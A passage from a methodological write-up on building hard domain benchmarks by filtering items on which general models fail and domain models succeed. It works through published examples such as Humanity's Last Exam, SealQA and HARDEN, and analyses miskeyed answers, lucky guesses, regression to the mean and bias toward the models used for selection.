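Published filters mostly check only whether models fail a question. No domain benchmark seems to document a full two-sided filter, with separate groups of general and domain models and a pass-rate requirement for each. One likely reason is that many fields lack a domain model strong enough to answer the questions. The published rules still show the advantages and drawbacks of different ways to measure failure.

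*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example, uses questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. Short-answer questions went forward only if the models could not solve them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and two rounds of expert review led to a public set of 2,500.

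This filter collects questions at or beyond the limit of current models, whatever the reason for the failure. It discards a question that leading models can already answer, even if most other models would fail it. Like other one-sided filters, it leaves people to catch wrong answer keys, and the contributor's written solution helps them do so. The multiple-choice rule favours questions with a tempting wrong option, for the reason given above. Passing the difficulty check does not guarantee that models will fail a question later. GPT-4o still scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to occasional correct guesses.

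Repeated attempts make the filter much stricter. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They tried each one on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both, and Llama-4-Scout, with and without web access. Their core set, SEAL-0, contains only the 111 questions that every model failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. A question with a true pass rate of 5% would remain after 10 attempts 60% of the time and after 15 attempts 46% of the time, so this rule removes many questions that models almost always fail. Pham and colleagues put difficult questions that did not meet the rule into a larger set, SEAL-Hard, which has 254 questions including the 111 in SEAL-0.

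Later results suggest that much of SEAL-0 is sound. GPT-5 with search tools correctly answered 48 of its questions (43.2%), so at least those have answers that a model can find. Pham and colleagues caution that GPT-5 may have had access to the published dataset. A two-sided filter would have provided some of this evidence before release.

Unlike a threshold, ranking items and keeping a fixed share always returns the number of items the builder asks for. In Schmidt (2026), *ActuBench*, a benchmark for actuaries, the pool had 200 generated multiple-choice items. Schmidt kept the 100 with the lowest average accuracy across the models he evaluated. The models averaged 7.8% on the hardest of these items but 94.1% on the easiest, and four models scored 98% on the whole set. The pool was so easy that even its hardest half was easy. With a threshold, the mined set would have been much smaller, and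 the builder would have known to improve the pool.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked their surgical samples, using the average error across a panel of models:

error(x) = (1/M) × Σ (1 − score of model m on sample x),

where M is the number of models in the panel and the sum runs over all of them. The scores range from 0 to 1, so a partly correct answer counts for something. Their hard subset has 952 of the original 376,602 samples. No model has to succeed on a sample for it to qualify, and here a domain requirement would have been difficult to add. The three medical models they tested had no consistent advantage over general ones, and a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had the best average rank. By the test in the previous section, this field had no usable domain group.

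The one-sided choice also suited their aim of testing whether general models improve when they can search a surgical library and use tools that locate objects in an image. A benchmark builder could make the filter two-sided by keeping only the samples that a model fails alone but passes with the library and tools. The resulting benchmark would test access to information and better vision, but not specialist training.

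### Counting failures across a panel

ARCH-B uses a less strict rule. It generated 200 candidate questions for each of 11 types, 2,200 in all, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. It kept a question for manual review if at most two of the four models answered it correctly. Of the 1,013 questions kept, 147 were answered correctly by no model, 256 by one and 610 by two.

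60% of the items sat exactly at the threshold, where one more correct answer would have removed them. Because each model answered only once, chance had a large effect on whether these items passed the filter. If each model had a 75% chance of getting an item right, independently of the others, the item would still pass 26% of the time. Giving each model eight attempts would remove most such items.

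The rule keeps many items that a stricter filter would remove, including ones that already separate strong models from weak ones. But it depends only on how many models fail, not which ones. On the final 354 questions, GPT-4.1 scored 78% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, while Pixtral Large scored 33%. An item that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer correctly easily meets the threshold if the other models fail it, even though some selection models can answer it. For hard-boundary selection, the builder has to specify which group of models must fail.

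Hua and colleagues tried to include disagreement directly. They scored each item's difficulty from the results of 14 models:

difficulty = (1 − μ) + 0.5 × variance,

where μ is the average score on the item and the variance measures how much the models' scores differ. The idea seems to be to favour items that are hard on average but not equally hard for everyone. On the 5,200 items they selected, the best overall score was 31.9, compared with 51.1 on the full benchmark.

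For items that are simply right or wrong, however, the variance term has no effect on which items the formula selects. The variance of such scores is μ(1 − μ), so

difficulty = (1 − μ) + 0.5μ(1 − μ) = (1 − μ)(1 + 0.5μ).

This value falls as μ rises, from 1 when every model fails to 0.625 when half pass and 0 when all pass, so ranking by the formula gives the same order as ranking by average score. An item that every model fails, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, always comes first.

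The term does matter when models can earn partial credit, as they can for naming some of the herbs in a prescription. Suppose two items each have an average score of 0.30. If every model scores 0.30 on the first, its difficulty is 0.70. If 30% of the models score 1 on the second and the rest score 0, its difficulty is 0.805, so the formula ranks the second item higher because it divides the models.

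Using the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would have changed the ranking even for right-or-wrong items. With 14 models, an item that one or two passed would then rank above an item that none passed. But neither version of the formula accounts for which models passed. Hua and colleagues' panel had 13 general models and one medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B. An item that only the weakest general model gets right, by luck, scores the same as an item that only the medical model gets right.

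### A two-sided rule from training data

The closest published rule to a two-sided filter comes from the selection of training questions. Cheng and colleagues wanted questions that a model could learn from by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for each correct answer. They ran a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one from the Qwen3-30B family 16 times on each question. They discarded a question if any of these conditions held:

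- The weak model passed at least 15 of the 16 attempts, so the question had little left to teach.
- The strong model never passed, which often meant an ambiguous question or a wrong key.
- The weak model had a higher pass rate than the strong one.

The last condition is the least obvious. Cheng and colleagues found that these questions often had wrong answer keys. They suspect that the weak model had memorised the same faulty questions and answers during training.

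Two subjects had further rules. In science, where automatic marking was less reliable, a question also needed a gap of at least 0.5 between the strong and weak models' pass rates. In mathematics, questions were dropped if the strong model passed at least 75% of attempts and led the weak model by no more than 6 in 16. Filtering by pass rate reduced the whole collection from 209,600 questions to 91,900. In science, only 3,600 of 31,700 remained, about 11%, which gives a rough idea of how many questions a demanding gap can remove.

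A benchmark builder can use this method by treating the general models as the weak models and the domain models as the strong ones. The three basic conditions would keep three of the six toxicology questions: antivenom, methanol and mushroom. The science rule would also remove the mushroom question, whose gap is 0.45.

The basic conditions alone are too loose for a benchmark, because they would keep a question that both models pass half the time. Such a question is useful for practice but doesn't separate the models. The third condition also needs a different interpretation, because when a general model beats a domain model, the cause may be the domain model's adaptation rather than a wrong answer key, as in the dose-conversion item. Cheng and colleagues used two general models, so their evidence about wrong keys may not apply here. Experts should review a sample of these items before the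 builder concludes that the keys are wrong.

### When too few items pass

If too few items pass, the builder can relax the thresholds, collect more questions, write new ones or rewrite old ones. Relaxing the thresholds takes the least work but produces a weaker benchmark. Models can do much of the writing, as long as every new item goes through the same sampling, filtering and expert review as the rest of the pool.

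Schmidt generated questions in stages, using a method that would suit most fields with a written syllabus. One model drafted a question and its answer from a learning objective and notes taken from Wikipedia. The same model, with a different setting, wrote three wrong options, each based on a particular mistake. A model from a different developer checked the question and then the options, and each could be repaired once. The checker rejected about three in five drafts the first time, and roughly three-quarters of those passed after repair. About one item in six still had a recorded fault, and Schmidt kept these in the collection with a warning. A benchmark builder should delete them or have an expert fix them.

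This method produces ordinary candidates, and most of them may be easy for general models. It is more efficient to steer the writing towards questions on which the two groups differ. A team led from the insurer AXA developed one way to do this, which Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, describe. The process starts with a question about a document, such as a contract:

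1. A strong model and a weak model answer the question using the document.
2. A third model compares the answers for correctness, coverage and reasoning.
3. It writes an instruction for changing the question so that the answers will differ more.
4. It rewrites the question accordingly, and the process repeats.

In the experiments, one strong language model did all the comparing, instructing and rewriting, with a different prompt for each job. The final questions became training data for Llama 3 8B, with the strong model's answers treated as correct. Llama's average accuracy on existing questions about three commercial contracts rose from 69.5% to 82.7%. Training on hard questions written without the repeated comparison raised it only to 75.8%. This is decent evidence that the process finds real weaknesses, since Llama improved on questions that didn't come from the process. However, the test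 covered only 491 questions and one weak model.

The process is seriously flawed as a source of benchmark items because it uses the strong model's answer as the key. That answer counts as correct even when the model has misread the contract. Vague wording can also cause disagreement, so a process that maximises disagreement will tend to find vaguely worded items. To mine benchmark items this way, a builder would need a key from a lawyer or the text of the contract, and would then need to measure both groups' pass rates again.

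*NanoFlux* (Anantha, Hor et al., 2025) comes closer to pairing a general model with a domain model. For medical questions, MedGemma-4B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet take turns as writer and solver. The writer combines ideas from 7 to 12 existing questions into a harder one and supplies an answer. OpenAI's o3, with web search, checks the question and answer, and later marks the solver's attempt. A filter rejects questions too similar to earlier ones. The system keeps a question if the solver fails it or solves it by a clearly different line of reasoning, and stops at 200 questions.

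Training on those 200 questions also raised Gemma 4B's score on MultiMedQA, a collection of medical question sets, from 35.6% to 61.2%, compared with 44.7% after training on the full original data. For a benchmark, however, a builder should keep only the questions that MedGemma writes and Claude fails, since these may be hard-boundary questions. The other half of the turns, in which Claude writes, produce questions that the general model can answer and the domain model can't. MedGemma should still have to answer each kept question in a fresh session, because knowing the answer to a question it constructed is easier than working it out from the question alone.

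Rewriting existing items has the advantage that the key is already known. Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, describe a search that makes a question harder while keeping its answer the same. A model first lists eight to eleven ways in which questions of that type could become more complex. It then writes 11 variants of an item, and other model calls check that each variant still contains the evidence for the original answer and looks realistic. The model under test answers each acceptable variant ten times. The lowest-scoring one becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search stops after four rounds. In symbols, it looks for the variant x′ that

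minimises s(x′), subject to s(x′) > 0 and the checks,

where s(x′) is the average score over the ten answers. The condition s(x′) > 0 throws out variants that the model never answers correctly, because those may have become impossible.

Kumaran and colleagues tried this on 200 items from each of three benchmarks in finance, biomedical research and contract law, with three sizes of Qwen3.5. The search lowered accuracy on 52.4% of the cases. Two simpler methods, which made a single rewrite with or without web access, lowered it on 12.7% and 13.3%. Some of the search's advantage may come from making more attempts, since the lowest of many ten-answer averages will sometimes be low by luck.

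It is also unclear how many of the harder items are still valid. Human reviewers accepted 39 of 40 rewritten items, although the automatic check had rejected half of the 40 for no longer supporting the original answer. Either the automatic check was far too strict or the reviewers missed real faults. In a later test on 21 pairs of finance items, the check agreed with the researchers 85.7% of the time, but that test is too small to settle the matter. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure whether items that became harder for one model were also harder for others. The search also requires up to 440 test answers for each original item.

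HARDEN's formula needs only a small change to produce hard-boundary questions. Instead of requiring some success from the model under test, the builder can require success from the domain models:

minimise G(x′), subject to D(x′) ≥ b and the checks.

The search would then reject rewritten questions that every model fails and favour those that only the general models fail. This version is untested. It would work only if the domain models handle the added complexity better than the general models do, but extra length or irrelevant detail may well reduce a small domain model's accuracy more than a large general model's.

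People can also do the rewriting, using models to measure their progress. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 23 reasoning tasks of an older benchmark with harder ones. The researchers tested each task on a general model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on a version of Gemini built for extended reasoning, revising it until both scored below 70%. This rule required both models to score low, but it didn't require a gap between them. The finished benchmark still separated the two types. The best general model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, on an average that weighs low task scores heavily. A filter like this can separate two groups when one is much stronger at the skill involved, but the builder finds out only after the benchmark is finished.

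Kazemi and colleagues also found that making a task longer does not always make it harder. One of the old tasks asked whether logical expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. Longer expressions barely affected the general model because it evaluated them directly as Python code. To make the task harder, the researchers had to replace "True" and "False" with statements that the model first had to judge. A builder whose domain questions keep turning out easy should read how the general models reach their answers. If they get an antivenom question right by copying the only number in it, the builder should add a second number rather than lengthen the case history.

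## Removing wrong answer keys and lucky results

Wrong answer keys can be rare in a question pool but common among the questions models fail, because a wrong key makes even an easy question look hard.

### How failures concentrate wrong keys

In an invented example, a pool has 10,000 items, of which 300 are miskeyed (their answer key is wrong). The general models fail 10% of the sound items and 90% of the miskeyed ones. They pass the other miskeyed items because they give the same wrong answer as the key. The builder then requires the domain models' answers to match the key.

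| Items left after each step | Sound | Miskeyed | Share miskeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9,700 | 300 | 3% |
| General models fail | 970 | 270 | 22% |
| Domain models also match the key, on 40% of sound items and 10% of miskeyed ones | 388 | 27 | 6.5% |
| The same, but domain models match 60% of the wrong keys | 388 | 162 | 29% |

The last row describes domain models that learned from the source of the wrong keys, such as an outdated textbook. With these models, the two-sided filter leaves a larger share of miskeyed items than the one-sided filter does.

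Each step changes the odds that an item is miskeyed by a simple ratio:

new odds = old odds × (share of miskeyed items kept / share of sound items kept).

Keeping the general models' failures multiplies the odds of a wrong key by nine (90/10). The domain requirement then divides them by four (10/40) or, with the outdated textbook, raises them by half (60/40). The requirement helps only if the domain models match wrong keys less often than they correctly answer the remaining sound items. A builder can't know these rates without checking some keys by hand. Checking a random sample of 100 mined items gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong keys. If six are wrong, the true share is probably between 2% and 13%.

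As general models improve, miskeyed items make up a larger share of the benchmark. If the models fail only 2% of the sound items but still fail 90% of the miskeyed ones, 194 sound items and 270 miskeyed ones remain, so 58% of the set is miskeyed.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had a similar problem. Hidden tests serve as the answer key, and a model succeeds if its code passes all of them. Three engineers had independently reviewed each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function, so correct code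 could fail. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so it can't show how much more common faults are among tasks that o3 fails, though a task that o3 solves every time is unlikely to have an impossible test.

A model can also succeed on a faulty item. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. A domain model can match a wrong answer key in the same way, which would make the item look sound.

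OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. When OpenAI later audited it, an automated pipeline flagged 200 of its 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers identified 249.

### How guesses look like knowledge

Items can also pass the filter by luck. Suppose a general model and a domain model know nothing about a subject and guess independently on questions with four options. The chance that the general model is wrong and the domain model is right is

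3/4 × 1/4 = 18.75%.

In a pool of 10,000 items, 1,875 would look like hard-boundary questions. Requiring three failures out of three from the general model and three successes out of three from the domain model leaves

(3/4)³ × (1/4)³ ≈ 0.7%,

or about 66 items. Most of the improvement comes from the domain model's attempts. A guesser fails three times in a row 42% of the time but succeeds three times in a row only 1.6% of the time. With the same six attempts, giving one to the general model and five to the domain model would leave only about seven items. The general model still needs several attempts to show that it fails consistently.

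These figures hold only if every attempt is a new guess, which is often unrealistic. A model's attempts all share the same training and usually the same prompt, so a model that is guessing may choose the same option each time. Buskila's models, for example, almost always repeated their answers. If a model always repeats its first guess, three attempts provide no more information than one, and the share of false hard-boundary questions returns to 18.75%. If each model repeats its first guess on a random half of the items and guesses independently each time on the rest, the share is 7.8%, about twelve times the figure for independent guesses on every item.

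Shuffling the options between attempts can help expose guessing. A model that tends to pick the third option will then give different answers on different attempts, and its pass rate will show that it is guessing. Shuffling won't help if a model has a stable mistaken belief, which is a source of bias rather than luck.

### Regression to the mean

Luck also exaggerates the gap between general and domain models on the items that remain. A builder selects items with extreme results, and some of those results are extreme by chance. When the models answer the same items again, the luck doesn't carry over, so the results tend to move back towards the average (regression to the mean).

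Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 100 real hard-boundary questions, which the general model passes 10% of the time and the domain model 90%. The other 900 are toss-ups that each model passes half the time. The table compares selecting items after one attempt per model with selecting them after eight independent attempts per model, keeping only those where the general model passes at most 25% of its attempts and the domain model at least 75%.

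| | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Real hard-boundary questions kept | 81 | 93 |
| Toss-ups kept | 225 | 19 |
| Gap between the models during selection | 100 points | 78 points |
| Expected gap in a fresh run | 21 points | 66 points |

With one attempt, most of the mined questions are toss-ups, and nearly four-fifths of the gap disappears when the same models are run again. Eight attempts remove most of the toss-ups, but the selection results still overstate the gap by 12 points.

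Humanity's Last Exam had a milder version of this problem. Its organisers screened the questions with o1 and other models, but o1 still scored 8.0% on the finished exam. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) warn in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress because of this randomness in the answers.

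The builder therefore can't publish scores from the attempts used for selection, and needs to run every model again on the mined set, in new sessions and without reusing stored answers. In the eight-attempt example, applying the same filter to a second set of eight attempts would leave about 86 items, almost all of them real hard-boundary questions. But the second set of scores would then be inflated too, because it was also used to select items, so the builder would need a third run for the published scores.

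A fresh run removes only the luck that varies between attempts. A model that repeated a lucky guess during selection will probably make the same guess again.

### How two benchmarks check their items

*DeonticBench*, the benchmark of legal and policy rules, built its hard subsets in two stages. o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every problem twice by writing a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. If any of the six attempts failed, the researchers marked the problem as potentially hard. Reviewers then repeatedly checked the marked problems and removed noisy or ambiguous ones. The final hard subsets contain 251 of the benchmark's 6,232 problems, and the remaining validated hard problems went back into the training data.

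One failure in six attempts is a weak sign of difficulty. If each model solves a problem 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, the problem still has a 47% chance of being marked. The first stage therefore leaves most of the filtering to the reviewers.

A failure also doesn't show what made a problem hard. On the hard subset about airline baggage fees, the three selection models scored 2.5% to 18.5% when they had to write a program without examples, and 78% to 91% when the prompt included worked examples. The baggage rules were the same, so much of the difficulty came from lacking something the examples supplied, such as the form of the program or a way of reading the rules. A reviewer who looks only at the question and its key would miss this.

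*DeonticBench* also guards against wrong keys by including with every problem a reference program that derives the listed answer from the rules and the facts. A model wrote these programs, and the researchers discarded a problem if two attempts failed to produce one that ran and gave the listed answer. This should catch many wrong keys, but the check isn't blind, and a model can write a program that reaches the listed answer through a faulty reading of the rules. Experts reviewed only a sample of the programs.

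Dong, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BENCHCOMPASS*, relied more on experts. Their benchmark covers payment systems, including card networks, currency exchange and bank transfers. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote questions from payment documents, and automatic checks and the removal of duplicates left 506 finalists. Four payment practitioners admitted 306 of them, or 60.5%, and excluded the other 200 for these main reasons:

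| Main reason for exclusion | Items |
|---|---|
| The rule applies to one provider or transfers poorly to others | 85 |
| The source is likely to change or gives too little support | 29 |
| The answer and marking guide don't match, or the marking is too strict | 26 |
| The question is ambiguous or leaves out a condition | 25 |
| The item is a near-duplicate, or its topic already has enough items | 14 |
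| The scenario is unrealistic or sensitive | 11 |
| The item reveals little about a model | 4 |
| Other | 6 |

The second, third and fourth reasons most directly affect whether the answer key is reliable. They account for 80 items, or 16% of the finalists, even though the automatic checks had already screened for weak evidence, ambiguity and unfair marking. The largest group may contain correct items that test one company's rules. A domain model can't identify these items, because it may have learned the rule and answer correctly.

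The practitioners first reviewed 30 items together to agree on their criteria, then divided up the rest and settled the results jointly. If Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 answered a question incorrectly despite having the source text, two experts checked it again, and the question was dropped if they disagreed. This is a sensible use of expert time because wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions that models fail. In a blind re-review of 60 random candidates, a second practitioner made the same admission decision on 57. That is good evidence that the practitioners applied the criteria consistently, but not that they would have reached the same answers without seeing the key.

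Dong and colleagues call 115 of the 306 admitted items "attack" items. They built these using a two-sided filter, selecting questions that a model failed on its own but answered correctly when given the source text. The correct answer with the text gives some assurance that the source supports the answer key. A model then rewrote each question to make a particular mistake tempting without changing the answer.

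One type of attack makes a general rule inapplicable but keeps the details that would normally trigger one of its sub-rules. Another relies on a rule that contradicts common expectations. For example, if a bank's terms count Saturday as a working day, a question might describe a transfer made late on Friday. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the answer or removed the evidence for it. The pipeline also recorded which kinds of attack worked, for use in later rounds.

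Of the questions that reached expert review, experts accepted 77% of those rewritten to mislead the model but only 54% of the ordinary ones, perhaps because the rewrites were based on questions that had already passed several checks. But any rewrite can introduce an error, since a detail added to mislead the model may change the correct answer.

Marking errors can also create a false gap. Dong and colleagues examined 20 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed without the source text and passed with it. In 19 cases, the first answer contained a real error. In the other case, the answer was essentially correct but didn't match the marking guide's wording.

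### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. The exam's maintainers responded with lower figures. They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions. After the first sample, they removed or revised questions with faults similar to those found in it. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

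Part of the disagreement is about how many experts it takes to reject an answer. The maintainers calculate that their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method and result. They prefer several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, because one reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that settles the question. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible listed option, but outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct without the options.

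These are good reasons not to delete a question after one objection, but even the maintainers' lower figure is high for an exam on which leading models scored below 10% at release. The maintainers also acknowledge that the original reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. After release, they invited the public to report errors and announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

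A later, larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

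Many of the revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the expertise or sources to decide, especially in engineering and the humanities. These figures therefore don't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong. Other corrections do affect scores. One medical question described a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the corrected key places it in the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A medical model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong, so a two-sided filter would probably have removed the question.

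The models' scores give a better idea of how many corrections mattered. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% with the original versions and 43.3% with the revised ones. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set, and most of the other models' results give the same figure. This is a rough guide to the share of faulty items, since some changes only fixed notation and some of the uncertain questions may also have wrong keys.

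After correction, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed questions and about 40% on the rest. This is consistent with some questions having entered the exam because their keys were wrong, although Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both sets. The corrections may also favour models slightly, because Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest some of them. No two models swapped places on the revised exam, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8.

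### A review protocol for mined items

A builder checking the mined set should start with the most suspicious items, especially those where general models from different developers confidently give the same answer and the key gives a different one. Zhai and colleagues likewise treated failure by several strong models as a reason for another expert check, but not as proof that the key was wrong.

1. Get a blind second answer. An expert in the topic answers the question without seeing the key or any model's answer, and with enough time to work it out. A mismatch should lead to a second opinion, not immediate deletion. In the invented example with 388 sound and 27 miskeyed items, suppose the expert disagrees with 15% of the sound keys and 90% of the wrong ones. The check flags 82 items, but 58 of them are sound. Of the 333 items it doesn't flag, only 3 are miskeyed.

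2. Check the source. A reviewer finds a current, authoritative source for the answer and records the passage and its date. It should be independent of the material from which the question came and, as far as the builder can tell, of the domain models' training data. An expert who learned from the same outdated textbook as the domain model may confirm its mistake in the first step.

3. Look for ambiguity. A reviewer tries to defend the answer that the general models gave most often. If it is correct under a reasonable reading, the question needs another condition or has to go. The reviewer also notes whether the answer depends on a country, a company or a date that the question doesn't mention.

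4. Run the models again. Once the wording and keys are final, every selection model answers each item in fresh sessions, with the options shuffled. The builder applies the original thresholds and drops the items that no longer meet them, then uses a separate set of attempts for the published scores.

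## Bias toward the models used for selection

Running the models again on the final items removes luck from the published scores. But reruns don't remove mistakes that one model makes every time and another model of equal ability never makes. When items are selected because of such mistakes, the benchmark partly measures how closely an evaluated model resembles the models used for selection.

### Equal models, unequal scores

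Suppose general models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly and share half their errors.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 700 | 100 |
| **A wrong** | 100 | 100 |

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 questions in a pool, and 100 of those questions are the same. If the builder keeps the 200 that A fails, A scores 0% on the benchmark and B scores 50%. If the builder keeps the 200 that B fails, the scores swap. The two models are equally good on the full pool, so the whole 50-point gap comes from the choice of selection model.

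The size of the gap depends on how much the errors overlap. On the items that A fails,

B's score = 1 − s,

where s is the share of A's errors that B also makes. If the two models' errors were independent, s would be 0.2 and B would score 80%, the same as on the pool. A close relative of A might have an s of 0.9 and score 10%. A low score on the mined set can therefore mean that a model is weak or that it resembles A, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

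Luck accounts for only a little of the gap in this example. Suppose A always fails 150 of the 200 items and passes the other 50 half the time. In a fresh run A passes about 25 of those 50, so its score rises from 0% to 12.5%. Further runs give about the same result, with B still 37.5 points ahead. Taking more attempts during selection doesn't remove the remaining gap. It screens out the items that A failed by chance, so A always fails nearly all the items that are left and scores close to 0% even in a fresh run.

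Selecting on a model's success has the opposite effect. Suppose domain models C and D each answer 120 of A's 200 failures correctly, 90 of them in common, and the builder keeps the 120 that C gets right. If B's successes are unrelated to C's, the scores are:

| Model | Used for selection? | Score on the 120 items |
|---|---|---|
| General A | Yes | 0% |
| General B | No | 50% |
| Domain C | Yes | 100% |
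| Domain D | No | 75% |

The 100-point gap between A and C follows from the selection rule. The 25-point gap between B and D is evidence about the two groups, but it may be too large. D answered 60% of A's 200 failures, and 75% of the ones that C answered. That increase could come from knowledge that both domain models have, or from a textbook or answering habit that they share.

Some published benchmarks rank the same models used to select their items, as LingLanMedBench does with its hard subset. Its selection averages over 14 models, which limits the influence of any one of them, but the models' scores still aren't independent of the selection.

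### Evidence that the choice of model matters

The most thorough test of this bias is a study of AFLite, the shortcut filter described earlier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models separately, calling the model used for filtering the adversary. Two of the sets, SNLI and the similar MNLI, consist of sentence pairs, and the other two consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers trained separate copies of the models for evaluation, so no copy was tested on items it had selected, and they averaged results over repeated runs to reduce the effect of chance.

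Filtering made the tests much harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it, and guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which adversary did the filtering, even when Phang and colleagues left out models that shared that adversary's pretrained base.

Part of that instability is noise. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few items can change the order. On the multiple-choice sets, where most scores stayed far above guessing, the stronger models generally remained ahead, although the exact order varied.

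Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the questions left by an adversary built on the same base model. Almost all the models fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Noise is a poor explanation for this pattern, because random reshuffling would have lowered the strongest models but also raised some of the weakest.

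They found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. Most models scored near chance on the second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, the target in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. This evidence is weaker because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues includes a real case like the equal-models example. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at finding answers in ordinary passages, with 73.3% and 73.5% of their answers matching the key exactly. Workers then wrote questions to fool BERT. On the questions that fooled it, BERT scored 0.0% and RoBERTa scored 7.3%.

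RoBERTa therefore shared about 93% of BERT's failures, and the selection penalty was 7 points rather than 50. With partial credit for overlapping words, BERT scored 17.1 and RoBERTa 16.7, so the penalty disappeared. But both models had learned the task from the same 23,100 questions, which probably made their errors more alike than those of models from different developers. Faulty questions would also raise the overlap, since both models would fail them.

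### When the items identify the model

Failures and successes can be so characteristic of a model that they work as a fingerprint. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use them to check companies that resell access to AI models. A customer who pays for an expensive model can't see whether the reseller has substituted a cheaper one. KBF builds a test for the expensive model in three steps:

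1. The genuine model proposes obscure numerical facts from specialist topics.
2. It answers each question three more times under slightly different settings, and KBF drops the questions on which its answers vary.
3. A small contrast model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same questions, and KBF drops those on which it agrees with the genuine model.

The auditor then asks the reseller's model the remaining questions and counts how often it gives the recorded answers. Those answers don't have to be true, because a wrong date or distance is useful if the genuine model repeats it and other models don't.

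Fang and colleagues tried this with 16 models. They detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier or a lower one, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. Such answers are also stable. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted its recorded answer on only 4.3% of its 681 questions, so asking the questions again would remove very little of the pattern.

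The third step resembles a two-sided filter because it keeps questions that one model answers consistently and another answers differently. In tests of 200 questions, KBF distinguished DeepSeek-V3.2 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95 of 100 random draws with this contrast step and in only 38 without it. DeepSeek was not the contrast model, so questions on which Claude disagreed with one small model also separated Claude from a quite different model.

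The choice of contrast model changed which questions survived. Fang and colleagues compared the surviving sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. Replacing Qwen3.5-9B with Phi-4 gave an overlap of 0.49 to 0.59, depending on the genuine model. Replacing Qwen with Llama-3.1-8B gave only 0.25 to 0.30, partly because Llama left far fewer questions. The Qwen and Phi-4 sets were equally good at detecting substitutions, so two filters can perform alike while keeping rather different questions.

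A benchmark marks answers against a verified key rather than one model's answers, which removes the false beliefs that make up part of a KBF fingerprint. The rest of the fingerprint remains, because the obscure facts a model happens to know are also characteristic of it. If the builder uses a domain model's own answers as the key, the false beliefs remain too.

### Checks that found little bias

Several teams have checked their own benchmarks for this bias. The best check comes from *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked linguists to write sentences that models would wrongly judge to be grammatical or ungrammatical. A sentence qualified if at least two of five models, each from a different developer, misjudged it. The final set has 100 sentences per language.

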